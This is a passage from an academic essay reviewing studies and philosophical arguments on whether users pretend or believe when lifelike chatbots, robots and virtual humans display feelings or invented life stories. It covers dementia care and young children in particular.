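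Finally, a chatbot can follow headlines, weather forecasts, sports scores and opinion polls, and comment on them from day to day. Roberts warns that a friendly and convincing character may persuade people to believe things that are false, unjustified or unethical. Novels also contain facts, and a reader can learn some of London's geography from the Sherlock Holmes stories, but readers don't normally use novels to decide what to do that day. Suppose a robot in the hall says, "It's going to rain this afternoon, and I hate getting wet." Its owner should probably take an umbrella because of the forecast and do nothing about the robot's dislike of getting wet, which is fiction. Nothing in the robot's voice or face distinguishes the two.

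### Make-believe that informs about the world

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain how people can learn facts from a fictional speaker. His examples are text chatbots and voice assistants, which have no bodies. Several major theories hold that words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows social conventions or has the right causal connection to what the words refer to. Mallory thinks that current chatbots fail these tests, so their output literally means nothing. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

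Mallory's solution is that the output has meaning within a game of make-believe in which a character is speaking, and the text or sound is a prop in Walton's sense. Props do not depend on anyone's intentions. An actor playing Brutus could use a banana as the dagger, even though the farmer who grew it never intended that use. Mallory's account therefore requires no author behind the chatbot's words, whereas Searle's makes the author's intention decisive. If Mallory is right, a company cannot turn its product into fiction just by intending it as fiction, because that depends on how customers use it.

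Mallory applies this to the best-known story about chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum's early program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, partly by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as evidence that even a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. If she had really believed the program was a person, he argues, she would have thought she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night.

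This is a good reply to Weizenbaum, but it rules out only the most extreme belief. She might still have thought that the program understood some of what she typed. Or she might have wanted privacy as people do when writing a diary, without believing or pretending anything about the program. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded, such as those who argue with a Twitter bot they believe is a person, and denies only that delusion is necessary or normal.

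Mallory uses Walton's distinction between content-oriented and prop-oriented make-believe to explain how people learn from the game. Children who pretend that the floor is lava are interested in the lava, so their game is content-oriented. Saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is prop-oriented, because people imagine the boot only to help them find a real town. Mallory thinks people treat a pocket calculator in this second way. They "ask" it for a sum and it "answers", though nobody supposes it understands arithmetic, and they can rely on the answer because the device consistently gives the right one. Whether to rely on a chatbot similarly depends on how its makers built and trained it.

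The robot in the hall mixes both kinds of make-believe in one sentence. Its hatred of getting wet is part of a story, while its forecast tells the owner about the weather. The second kind is meant to guide real decisions, so a false forecast does the same damage whether or not the owner remembers that she is playing a game. Mallory's account shows that a fictional character can be a source of knowledge. It also means that makers cannot excuse a false forecast because the character is fictional.

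### An apology from a fictional character

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, accept Mallory's account of factual statements for the sake of argument, but deny that it extends to apologies. Text chatbots apologise often. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, it replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", asked what the topic had been, and said it wanted to help make things right. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in a story it had written was a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part".

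Pretending that a chatbot has asserted something about the weather can help a user find out about the weather. An apology works differently because it is something the speaker does. In a serious apology, the speaker accepts responsibility, expresses remorse and commits to behaving better. A user who pretends that a chatbot has done all this learns nothing about the world outside the pretence and only adds to the story about the character.

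Magnus and colleagues give the example of a computer game character that apologises for stealing from the player's character. The theft and the apology both belong to the story. In their second example, the character apologises for forgetting the player's birthday. The birthday is real, but the player would still have to imagine the regret.

Magnus and colleagues argue against treating companion chatbots as simply characters in a role-playing game, where an imaginary apology is all that anyone expects. Replika's website calls it "the AI companion who cares", which invites customers to think of it as a companion to them, not to a character they are playing. Magnus and colleagues allow that users might learn how serious an error was from a better chatbot's apologies, if it apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

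Magnus and colleagues are right that pretending cannot turn these replies into real apologies. They seem too strict in looking for value only in what the pretence reveals about the world, since a polite phrase can make a conversation easier without conveying information. Fischer's railway robot, which should sound sorry about a delay, is an example. But apologies can also change how people feel about the machine. In a 2010 study that Magnus and colleagues cite, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found that when a robot apologised, people felt closer to it and judged it more competent and likeable. This benefits the manufacturer. The customer who lost $130 may feel better too, but nobody has yet taken responsibility for the loss. The company could do so by apologising in its own name and offering a refund.

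The same argument applies to "I missed you", which is also about the speaker. People can enjoy pretending it is true, but the pretence gives them no information for deciding whether to keep a subscription.

### What make-believe leaves unresolved

In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) consider chatbots that detect and imitate emotion. Critics worry that users who respond to these chatbots as if they were people may become dependent on them, lose autonomy, be exploited or become deluded. Some who compare the chatbots to interactive fiction see little cause for alarm. Friend and Goffin conclude that the comparison helps explain how people and AI interact but "does not resolve the ethical concerns".

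That verdict seems right for embodied agents too. Make-believe addresses worries about delusion most directly, and worries about dependence much less well. People can spend more time and money than they intended on a video game without ever mistaking its characters for real people, and a character that remembers their troubles may be harder to stop talking to. Pretending also doesn't protect them from exploitation by a company that has tested several farewells and kept the one that stopped the most people from leaving.

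## Whether users pretend or believe

Defenders and critics of the make-believe view disagree partly about a factual question, whether users are pretending. Suppose a woman tells her robot that she loves it. If she is pretending, the Sparrows' objection to comfort that rests on a mistake does not apply to her. If she believes that the robot loves her back, she is not playing the game that Clark and Fischer describe. She might also be doing neither, because according to the media equation, people respond socially to machines out of habit, without first working out what they are dealing with.

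### What each view predicts

| | If users pretend | If users believe | If users respond automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they speak to the agent | Socially, though some decline to play and others stop when they like | Socially, for as long as the belief lasts | Socially, whoever they are and whatever they know about computers |
| How they answer questions about it | They say the machine has no feelings, but may describe the character's | They say it has feelings | They sincerely say it has no feelings, however they have just behaved |
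| How they react to a plainly false claim, such as a virtual human's memories of college | They enjoy it as a story | They accept it, or feel cheated once they see through it | They respond as they would to a person's story, without considering whether it is true |

All three views predict friendly talk, so it is poor evidence for any of them. Bodily reactions are poor evidence for the same reason. In one experiment that Clark and Fischer describe, people watched a video of a man punching and choking Pleo, a small robot dinosaur. They were more aroused than people who watched him stroke it, and said they felt more pity. But in another experiment, 150 women watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias*, in which a mother grieves for her daughter. About a fifth of them cried, though presumably none thought that the actress had lost a child. Measuring bodily reactions may therefore not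 distinguish pity for an imaginary dinosaur from pity for a robot that the viewer thinks can suffer.

### Greetings, batteries and "half living"

Looking at who declines to talk socially at all is more informative. Clark and Fischer compare how often people returned a robot's greeting in three settings. In one study, the humanoid robot Robovie greeted children and teenagers and offered to shake hands, and 97 per cent responded in kind. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent returned a greeting from Smooth, the drinks robot. In a laboratory, only 40 per cent returned one from a robotic wheelchair.

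These figures support Clark and Fischer's point that social responses cannot be wholly automatic. They don't show that the people who answered were pretending, or that the others had recognized a deception, since many people also ignore greetings from humans handing out leaflets. The robots, settings and people also differed, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the rates so different.

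People also responded differently to the same robot. In one of Fischer's studies, people had to direct Aibo, the robot dog, along a route, and Aibo began by asking how they were. One woman said she was good, asked how Aibo was and laughed. Another participant waited two seconds and said "Go straight." Fischer calls people who return the greeting "players", and found that they were more likely than the others to use complete sentences and to call the robot "he" or "she". Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010) saw a similar split among people who typed messages to a robot receptionist at the entrance to a university building. About half began with a greeting, and these people were also more polite and told the robot more about themselves. Clark and Fischer think the woman's laugh in the Aibo study shows that she was self-conscious about pretending. That seems right, but most replies to robots don't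 include such a clue.

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) studied an online forum where Aibo's owners described it as angry, or as "very sad and distressed". One wrote, "I feel I care about him as a pal", and another counted Aibo as part of the family. Yet 75 per cent of the postings contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". Clark and Fischer conclude that owners distinguished the character from the machine.

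The postings show that owners knew Aibo was a robot, but not whether they thought it felt anything. A vet can write about a dog's kidneys without doubting that the dog is in pain, and an owner could likewise discuss Aibo's battery while believing that Aibo was unhappy. But "he's sad" could also have been a short way of saying that Aibo's eyes had turned red, which was its signal for sadness.

Kahn and colleagues (2012) asked more directly, putting 40 questions to 90 participants aged 9 to 15 after they had spent 15 minutes with Robovie. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent said both. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no and 38 per cent would not commit themselves. One said, "he's half living, half not".

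Clark and Fischer attribute the apparent conflict between the answers to the questions, because "Robovie" can mean the machine or the character. A participant who took it to mean the character when asked about feelings and the machine when asked about selling would have given two sensible answers. But Friedman and Tasimi's point about dogs applies here too, because someone who thought of Robovie as a kind of animal would have given the same two answers. The 38 per cent are harder for the make-believe view to explain. People who know they are pretending can usually stop to answer a serious question. A child playing that a tree stump is a bear will normally say, if asked, that it is not really a bear. These participants were old enough to know that films are fiction, yet many of them could not say what Robovie was.

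### Politeness to a desktop computer

Reeves and Nass explained the media equation through evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human, so people evolved quick, automatic responses to social behaviour. Computers that give praise or take turns set off the same responses. Nass and Youngme Moon later suggested a different mechanism, which *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) summarises. People learn social rules, such as not hurting others' feelings, so thoroughly that they follow them like a script. Once the script starts, they stop looking for signs that the rule doesn't apply.

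Both explanations differ from anthropomorphism, which Reeves and Nass understood as a conscious belief that something has human characteristics. A user could be polite to a computer by reflex and still sincerely deny that it has feelings.

The best-known evidence is an experiment that Nass and colleagues published in 1994. A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person is asking, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way. Those who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on an index of 21 ratings, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other room.

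Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment using the original scripts. CASA, short for "Computers Are Social Actors", is another name for the theory. The original comparison had 10 people in each group, whereas Heyselaar's had 132 people in all. Both of Heyselaar's groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7. The 1994 students had also given less varied ratings when they answered on the same machine, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar found no such difference.

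Heyselaar thinks the effect depends on novelty. In the early 1990s, even students who used computers daily mostly used them for email and word processing, and a machine that commented on their performance was new to them. Other tests of the theory partly fit this pattern. Researchers found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. However, chatbots were hardly an old technology in 2003, and novelty is a flexible explanation because, once the results are known, it is easy to decide which machines had become familiar.

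*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* offers better support. It reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29, but finds that older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still respond to computers socially. The older group is not much younger than the original Stanford students would be now. However, the 1994 experiment had only 10 people in each group, and an experiment that small can easily exaggerate an effect, so some of the decline since then may reflect an inflated original result rather than a change in how people behave. Heyselaar also mentions that people today might assume the two computers share data, and so be polite to both.

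Later studies with robots and chatbots have had mixed results. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch tested an idea from Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), *Are People Polite to Computers?*, on people's ratings of robots, but their data did not support it. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which closely repeats a 2019 study of text-only chatbots, found that a conversational, human style still made a chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the 2019 study.

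These results count against the claim that everyone responds automatically to every medium. They are weaker evidence about how people respond to virtual humans. The 1994 researchers deliberately removed anything human from their computer, which had no face or voice and called itself "this computer". An agent that smiles and asks about the user's day supplies the cues they left out. If Heyselaar is right, people will eventually get used to those cues too, but nobody has yet shown this for lifelike faces.

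### Stories the character could not have lived

Any adult can work out that a virtual human's account of its own childhood is false. If users believed what such characters said about themselves, some would probably feel cheated. Timothy Bickmore and colleagues tested this in 2009 with an animated exercise counsellor that encouraged older adults to walk more.

The 26 participants, 21 of them women, were aged 54 to 67. They talked to the counsellor on their home computers, up to once a day, and received a dollar for each day they completed a conversation. Besides discussing exercise, the counsellor told them stories from a human life. It introduced these to a randomly chosen half of the participants as stories about itself, and to the other half as stories about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor. Apart from this difference and the pronouns, the scripts were almost identical. People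 took part for 5 to 37 days, with an average of 29. After each conversation they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they enjoyed the stories, how much they looked forward to talking to the counsellor and how dishonest they felt it was.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the stories | Higher when the counsellor told them as its own |
| Chance of talking to the counsellor on a given day | Higher when the counsellor told them as its own |
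| Looking forward to the conversations | No significant difference; nearly everyone gave high ratings |
| Feeling that the counsellor was dishonest | No significant difference; the average was 1.69 after the first conversation |
| Steps walked each day | Higher when the stories were about a friend |

The researchers had worried that people would resent the invented autobiography, but few seem to have. Some users had asked for one. After a month with an earlier counsellor, which was open about living inside a computer, one participant said, "I wish she could imitate a real person's life in her answers". Bickmore and colleagues concluded that users will accept a fictional life story if it would be plausible for a human in the character's role.

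The low dishonesty ratings fit the make-believe view well, but they have other possible explanations. Participants might have thought the stories were based on a real counsellor's life, or might never have wondered about them. The researchers did not ask whether people believed the stories. With 13 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest difference. Both groups also heard false claims, because an animated character has no friends who are exercise counsellors either. A group that heard the same stories introduced as fiction would have better tested whether people minded the pretence.

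Bickmore and colleagues suggest that the curious result for walking may have occurred because people took a more human counsellor, or its advice, less seriously. If so, those users treated the counsellor somewhat like an entertainer, as the make-believe view would predict. But the trial was small, and Bickmore and colleagues offered this as only one possibility.

Nasihati Gilani and colleagues asked a similar question using spoken conversation. Their comparison was better because some of their characters admitted to being artificial. They recruited 60 people through Craigslist. Each person swapped stories with two characters, asking each one ten questions and then answering the same questions in turn. Arnold told stories about himself, and Arron told stories about people he knew. A third of the participants met animated characters who talked as though they were human, a third met animated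 characters who said they were virtual, and a third watched video recordings of real people telling the human stories. Half of each group met Arnold first and the other half met Arron first, making it a three-by-two design.

People rated Arnold more trustworthy than Arron, with an average of 3.95 out of 5 against 3.55, and said they had told him more about themselves. He also scored higher overall on one of two measures of rapport, and on the other only when the characters had a human past. The researchers found no sign that people trusted the animated Arnold less when he claimed to have been to college than when he admitted that he was software.

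These differences appeared only in the questionnaires. Participants were no more likely to tell Arnold a story than Arron, and they talked longest to whichever character they met second. Trust was also one of 30 personality ratings, and one or two of those could differ by chance. Unfortunately, the researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the college story, and someone can find a character trustworthy because he is pleasant company.

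A study that Nasihati Gilani and colleagues cite gives a clearer hint of pretence. Swift-Spong and colleagues (2016) used a small Nao robot as an exercise coach for teenagers and gave it one of two life stories, either as a robot or as a traveller from another planet. The teenagers' activity and their ratings of the coach did not differ between the two stories. Probably few of them believed that the coach came from another planet, so they could evidently tolerate a false life story without believing it.

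### What people mean when they call a chatbot conscious

An invented past is easier to recognise as fiction than an invented feeling. The newest evidence on feelings comes from surveys about text-only chatbots. Peters (2026) reports in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most participants in surveys by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) and Kang and colleagues (2025) called ChatGPT conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. Most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious.

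Peters's summary overstates how sure the public is. Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States and reported that a majority would attribute some possibility of consciousness to such systems. That majority includes people who thought it unlikely. Even so, a user who thinks a character might feel lonely is not simply pretending.

Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "ChatGPT is conscious". They differ in whether the speaker treats the statement as true when reasoning and making decisions, and in how the speaker responds to evidence against it.

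| Attitude | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Saying it to gain something, such as customers |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems expected |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing support for a group, such as an online community |
| Imaginative affirmation | Treating it as true in imagination, to enjoy the conversation |
| Acceptance | Acting on it as a policy, perhaps out of caution, without judging it true |
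| In-between belief | Sincerely saying it, while other reactions suggest the opposite |
| Unbiased belief | Believing it, but ready to change their mind |
| Biased belief | Believing it and explaining away the evidence against it |
| Non-bizarre delusion | Clinging to a possible but implausible belief, at a cost to their own life |
| Bizarre delusion | Building it into something fantastical, such as a godlike AI |

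Peters's example of "strategic pretence" is a company that advertises its chatbot as caring while a page on its website denies that the chatbot is sentient. The term is confusing here because it does not describe users who play along. The users Clark and Fischer have in mind engage in imaginative affirmation. They treat the chatbot as conscious within the game and can, without contradiction, believe outside the game that it is not.

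Full belief is different because it affects people's decisions outside the conversation, as when the woman leaves dinner early because she thinks her robot is lonely. Believing that an agent is conscious need not be foolish. In Peters's example, a newcomer who knows little about AI infers that a chatbot is conscious because it talks like a person, much as people infer consciousness in one another from behaviour. Peters calls this belief unbiased if the newcomer drops it after learning more.

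The taxonomy makes the Robovie figures look less definite. A 12-year-old who said that Robovie had feelings may have believed it, been continuing the game, or been giving the answer the adults seemed to want. The 38 per cent who would not say whether Robovie was alive do not fit neatly into any category. Peters's in-between believers say one thing and react in ways that suggest another, whereas many of these children seem to have held a fairly clear view that Robovie was something between living and not living.

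Peters's distinctions come from philosophical analysis, and nobody has yet counted how many users fall into each group. Asking users only whether ChatGPT is conscious would not distinguish the cautious, the playful and the deluded. The analysis suggests that researchers could instead ask about the character and the machine separately, present evidence against consciousness, and then see whether users change their answers or any decision that depended on them.

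### Why asking people is not enough

Even careful questions rely on people being able to report how they think of a robot. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, a commentary on Clark and Fischer's article, points out that this is a separate ability from thinking of the robot in that way. A survey may be the first time a participant has considered the matter, and the answer may depend on how much effort they put into it. They also have to remember what they were thinking during the conversation. Some will keep pretending when asked about the robot's feelings, while others will answer about the machine.

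Robots make this harder because they don't fit existing categories. In a survey that Rueben mentions, people rated a robot low on experiences such as pain and hunger but moderate on agency, which includes memory and self-control, whereas animals usually have both and objects have neither. People also have to respond to a robot quickly, which may leave them little time to notice that they are treating it as a depiction. Specialists in human-robot interaction still disagree about how people manage to treat a robot as both an agent and an artefact, so someone who has just met one probably can't explain it on a questionnaire.

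Clark and Fischer can explain away children's muddled answers by saying that people may grasp the difference between machine and character without being able to describe it. But if people cannot describe how they see a robot, their descriptions cannot confirm the make-believe view either.

Researchers can try to avoid the problem with implicit measures, which infer attitudes from behavior such as reaction times. For example, a person might be quicker to pair robots with words about thinking than with words about objects. Li, Terfurth, Woller and Wiese (2022) found that implicit measures of how far people see minds in robots do not correlate with explicit ones, such as questionnaires. Peters notes that studies of consciousness in AI have so far relied entirely on what people say.

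The implicit result does not show that the spoken answer hides a person's true belief. Someone who has watched many films about thinking robots may quickly link robots with thinking without believing that any real robot thinks. Brain scans are similarly hard to interpret. Özdem and colleagues (2017) found more activity in a brain region involved in understanding other minds when people believed that a human, rather than a program, controlled a robot's action. That suggests people keep track of who they think is in control, but it does not show whether they think the robot has feelings of its own.

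### Invented pasts and invented feelings

The studies suggest that whether users pretend or believe depends on what they might be wrong about. Few participants seem to have mistaken a robot or an animated figure for a human. Adults also seem to tolerate an invented life story. The older adults in Bickmore's trial gave little sign of feeling wronged, whether they treated the life story as fiction or didn't think about it, although they were volunteers in a university study and risked nothing by enjoying the stories.

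Pretence is least convincing as an explanation when users attribute feelings to a character. Many of the children who met Robovie said that it had feelings, and in surveys most adults will not rule out that a chatbot has experiences. Some of these people are surely playing along or being polite to the researcher, but proponents of the make-believe view have no evidence that nearly all of them are. Critics of that view have no better evidence that nearly all of them believe the character has feelings. Many users probably have no settled view and form one only when somebody asks or when something depends on it, such as whether to leave a robot alone for a week.

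Designers can therefore rely on most adults to treat a character's childhood in Ohio as a story, or at least not to mind it. They have much less reason to assume that adults will treat "I was lonely without you" the same way. None of these studies lasted longer than about five weeks or followed people who had chosen an agent as a companion. The main evidence on those users comes from interviews and from their conversations with text chatbots.

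## People with dementia and young children

To treat an agent as fiction, a person has to keep in mind both that a character is speaking and that the speaker is a machine. Most adults can do this easily. Someone with dementia may have lost the ability, or may have it only on some days, and a two-year-old has barely begun to develop it. The argument that lifelike agents are acceptable because users know they are playing along is most likely to fail for these two groups.

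### AMPER's storytelling agent

The storytelling agent that Aylett and colleagues compared to film and theatre belongs to a Scottish project called AMPER, or Agent-based Memory Prosthesis to Encourage Reminiscing. Reminiscence therapy encourages people with Alzheimer's disease to talk about their past, which exercises the memories they still have and can improve their quality of life. *Demonstration of the AMPER System for Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease* (Wilson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that the person and a carer use together on a large tablet. An animated character greets them and offers up to three "stories", which are sets of pictures, recordings or videos from a BBC archive. The character describes each item and asks a question about it. For a 1970s picture of Billy Connolly, it says that a Scottish comedian is performing on a talk show and asks whether they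 have any favourite comedy performances. A language model writes the character's lines, and people check them before they are spoken.

The designers asked themselves four questions about deception, and answered them in *Embodied Conversational Agents*.

| Question | The designers' answer |
|---|---|
| Are we deceiving people into trusting an artificial system? | Possibly, but people can trust a system that they know is a fiction |
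| Should we use it to encourage people to disclose sensitive information? | No, but they may do so anyway, and we must treat what they say responsibly |
| Should we take users' vulnerability into account? | Absolutely, since belief and make-believe may affect them differently |
| If this is deception, does it matter if the outcome is good? | Yes, and we must monitor its effects, though a human-like fiction may be acceptable and even desirable |

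The designers think their decisions to avoid invented life stories and companionship spare vulnerable users many of the serious problems with such agents. A companion builds an emotional relationship whether or not a service needs one, and the designers associate such products with companies that encourage dependence and make money from users' data.

These decisions rule out lines such as "I missed you", but the character's human-like manner and encouraging feedback still give much of the impression of a living listener. The second answer is also hard to reconcile with the app's purpose. Even a question about comedians could soon lead someone who watched Connolly with their late husband to talk about his death.

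Since 2023 the project has chosen its characters and tested the app on healthy people. *Case study in choosing a graphical character to support reminiscence therapy* (Aylett, Pappa and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine advisers, including representatives of a dementia carers' network, preferred an older, human-like 3D cartoon. The team then shortlisted eight commercially available characters, and healthy adults aged 59 to 87 rated them for qualities such as kindness and trustworthiness. The average trustworthiness score was about two-thirds of the maximum, according to *Co‐creation design of virtual agents for reminiscence therapy in dementia care* (Parra, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Users will be able to choose among four of the characters.

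Jamieson, Lim and colleagues (2025) then had 18 pairs of healthy older adults try the app. The pairs spent about four minutes on each story and found the app easy to use. In interviews, participants suggested giving the character more personality. That could mean a livelier voice, but it could also lead the designers to give the character an invented past, which they had ruled out.

The University of Strathclyde's *AMPER Proof of Concept Study* is a planned trial of an app with a character, involving 40 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. According to its registry entry, participants will use the app at home with a carer for 12 weeks, half with content matched to their interests and age and half with random content. Jamieson and colleagues still described the trial as upcoming in December 2025. The registered aims cover memory, quality of life and acceptance of the technology,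 but not whether participants think the character is alive. Both groups will use the app with a character, so the trial cannot show what difference the character makes.

### Older adults and an emotional robot

Van Maris and colleagues tested Pepper, a humanoid robot, in two retirement villages, hoping to lay the groundwork for studies of people with dementia. Pepper told residents about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds in eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. The emotional version of the robot spoke faster and at a higher pitch to appear happy, and lowered its head to appear sad. Ten people met the emotional version for four sessions and a neutral version for the other four, in varying order. Another four met only the neutral version. A hidden experimenter prompted the robot to continue at the right moments.

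The ten participants rated the two versions similarly for trust, likeability, intelligence and everything else the researchers measured. However, they found Pepper more socially present than did the four who met only the neutral robot, and they agreed more strongly with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". Most people's attachment to the robot was low or medium, and it did not grow over the four weeks.

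In interviews afterwards, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said it had, and all three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Two of them were the only participants highly attached to the robot, so recognising its emotions as false was not associated with weaker attachment. Others said they had not been deceived because they knew it was a machine.

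The study is somewhat reassuring about healthy older people, but not about people with dementia. Even for healthy people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect in a group of ten, and they had deliberately kept the emotional displays mild. They also excluded two of the seventeen original participants for scoring below 15 out of 30 on a test of cognitive ability. Those two might have been the most likely to take Pepper's happiness as real.

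### Robot animals in care homes

More of the evidence on people with dementia comes from robot animals, which make noises but do not talk. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes that used inexpensive robot cats and dogs. In one home, a care worker called Flora showed a robot cat to a resident called Elisabeth without saying what it was. "Is it alive?" Elisabeth asked. She stroked it and asked whether it would pee indoors, and Flora assured her that "he" would not. When Elisabeth asked the cat if it was hungry, Flora said that he didn't eat any food.

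Both of Flora's answers were true, but they left Elisabeth free to think that the cat was real. Persson and colleagues found that care workers often gave responding to a resident's feelings priority over making it clear that the animal was a robot. Residents treated the robots as living animals, as objects or as something in between. Some enjoyed an animal they knew was fake, and others were afraid of one they thought was real, so one cannot tell from a resident's smile whether she believes the animal is real.

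People who mistake a robot for a live animal can feel burdened by it. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a 2021 review, describes people who refused a robot cat because they did not want the responsibility of looking after it. One man asked for a cage and collar for his robot pet and became frustrated because he felt he had to care for it.

Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, interviewed 22 staff from eight Irish nursing homes, seven of whom had used pet robots with residents. One described a woman so possessive of a robot cat that she would not let anyone else hold it, including residents who thought it was real. The home tried to get more robots. Most staff who described such attachments did not present them as bad. Another interviewee thought a robot had to look like the real animal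 to work, especially for someone with dementia. But a more realistic robot is also easier to mistake for a live animal.

Clinicians disagree about whether this is wrong. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 clinicians and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*. One, who claimed to be "an unbelievably honest doctor", felt that using robots somehow deceived people and that it was a matter of dignity. The doctor did not object to a stuffed toy, but thought that staff present Paro, the robot seal, as something else. Another compared the robots to a toy car, saying that nobody thinks a child playing with one has been betrayed and that what matters is that the person feels comfortable.

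The toy car comparison suits a resident who enjoys the robot as a toy, but it is a poor one for a resident who thinks the robot is alive, because a child playing with a toy car normally knows that it isn't a real car.

### Dolls, bus stops and comforting untruths

Supporters of lifelike agents can point to practices that many care homes already accept. One is doll therapy, which uses baby dolls that some residents take for real babies. *Therapeutic Doll Interventions for People Living with Dementia in Care Homes*, a 2024 review, finds the therapy promising for reducing distress and improving well-being. It contrasts such approaches with antipsychotic drugs, which care homes still use widely and which can cause sedation and falls. Some homes also build fake bus stops, which *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* (Lorey, 2019) discusses. Residents who want to leave sit at the stop and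 wait for a bus, where staff can watch over them, instead of wandering off and getting lost.

One argument is that if a care home may let a resident believe a doll is a baby because it calms her, it may also let her believe a virtual human is pleased to see her. The public seems to have some sympathy with this. On average, readers of Rosero and colleagues' story about Maria, whose robot says her dead husband will be home soon, approved of the lie.

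Critics object that these practices treat adults as children. *Can Doll therapy preserve or promote attachment*, a small pilot study, reports this objection and the objection that carers are using an illusion to make patients think they are relating to a real child. Some also worry that people seated at a fake bus stop could be stigmatised. A resident who once ran a business might be mortified to learn that staff had watched her wait for a bus that did not exist. Her dignity is at stake even if she never finds out, because people around her know something about her situation that she doesn't.

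One reply is that dolls can respect people's dignity if staff offer them as a choice. *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence*, a paper about a robot baby for people with dementia, cites Mitchell and Templeton for this view. Offering a choice helps answer the charge of condescension more than the charge of deception, since a woman who picks up the doll thinking it is a crying baby has not chosen a doll.

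The comparison with doll therapy seems strongest when a resident is distressed, the untruth comforts her and the realistic alternative is a sedative. That supports occasional use under staff supervision, but it does not extend easily to a talking agent that is always on. A doll makes no claims, so the resident makes up the whole story and a carer can follow it. An agent that generates its own replies could tell her that her mother is on her way, or that she needn't take her tablets. AMPER's designers avoid that danger by checking every line beforehand and having a carer present.

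### A robot with a relative's voice

Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, interviewed 67 people in Switzerland: 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers. The participants watched a video of the robot Pepper and discussed it, wearable devices and home sensors. Deception came up only in discussion of the robot, particularly when the interviewers raised the idea of giving it a loved one's voice.

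Most of those quoted disliked the idea. One older person, who wanted to be able to respond to a son as a son, said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." A family carer didn't want a father to feel that the robot was his child, and thought "Pepper should be Pepper". One professional carer expected a client without advanced dementia to realise the robot was not a real person, but thought using it with someone more severely affected would be "fooling" them.

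One professional carer described an occasion when her own mother, who had dementia, was raging and staff telephoned for help, but no one in the family could go to her. The carer said she would have been glad at such a moment to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her voice.

This is the best case for the idea, because the mother was suffering and her daughter's voice might have calmed her. But the voice would work largely by making the mother think her daughter was there. If she later told her daughter about the conversation, the daughter would have to pretend to remember it or reveal the trick. A recording or a phone call from the daughter, if she could manage one, would let the mother hear the same voice without misleading her about who was speaking. The interviewees were reacting to a video, and the study does not show how a person with dementia would respond to such a robot.

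### When children understand depictions

Children learn to understand different kinds of depiction at different ages. Judy DeLoache and colleagues (1998) found that nine-month-olds tried to grasp objects shown in photographs, whereas by 19 months children mostly pointed at them. Children take longer to understand scale models. In an experiment DeLoache published in 1987, children watched an adult hide a tiny toy in a model of a room, then looked for a larger toy hidden in the same place in the real room. Most three-year-olds found it, but most children about six months younger did not, although they remembered where the tiny toy was.

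Television confuses children for even longer. John Flavell and colleagues (1990) showed children a bowl of popcorn on a television screen and asked what would happen if someone turned the set upside down. Many three-year-olds said the popcorn would spill, while four-year-olds generally knew it would not. By about four, children can also tell one fictional world from another. Deena Skolnick and Paul Bloom (2006) found that children of this age believed Batman would think Robin was real but SpongeBob was make-believe.

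Children aged four and older may still be misled by a talking character, because it can react to them and use their names, unlike the popcorn on the screen or Batman. A robot that answers a child's question gives her some of the evidence she would use to decide that a person or an animal was listening. The participants aged 9 to 15 who met Robovie were well past these milestones, and many still would not say whether it was a living being.

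### From soft toys to toys that talk back

In *Embodied Conversational Agents*, AMPER's designers remark that people do not think they are deceiving a child by giving her a soft toy, and are not horrified if she talks to it. An ordinary teddy bear does not deceive her, because she decides what it says and when it is tired, she can change her mind, and nobody else is using it to tell her anything.

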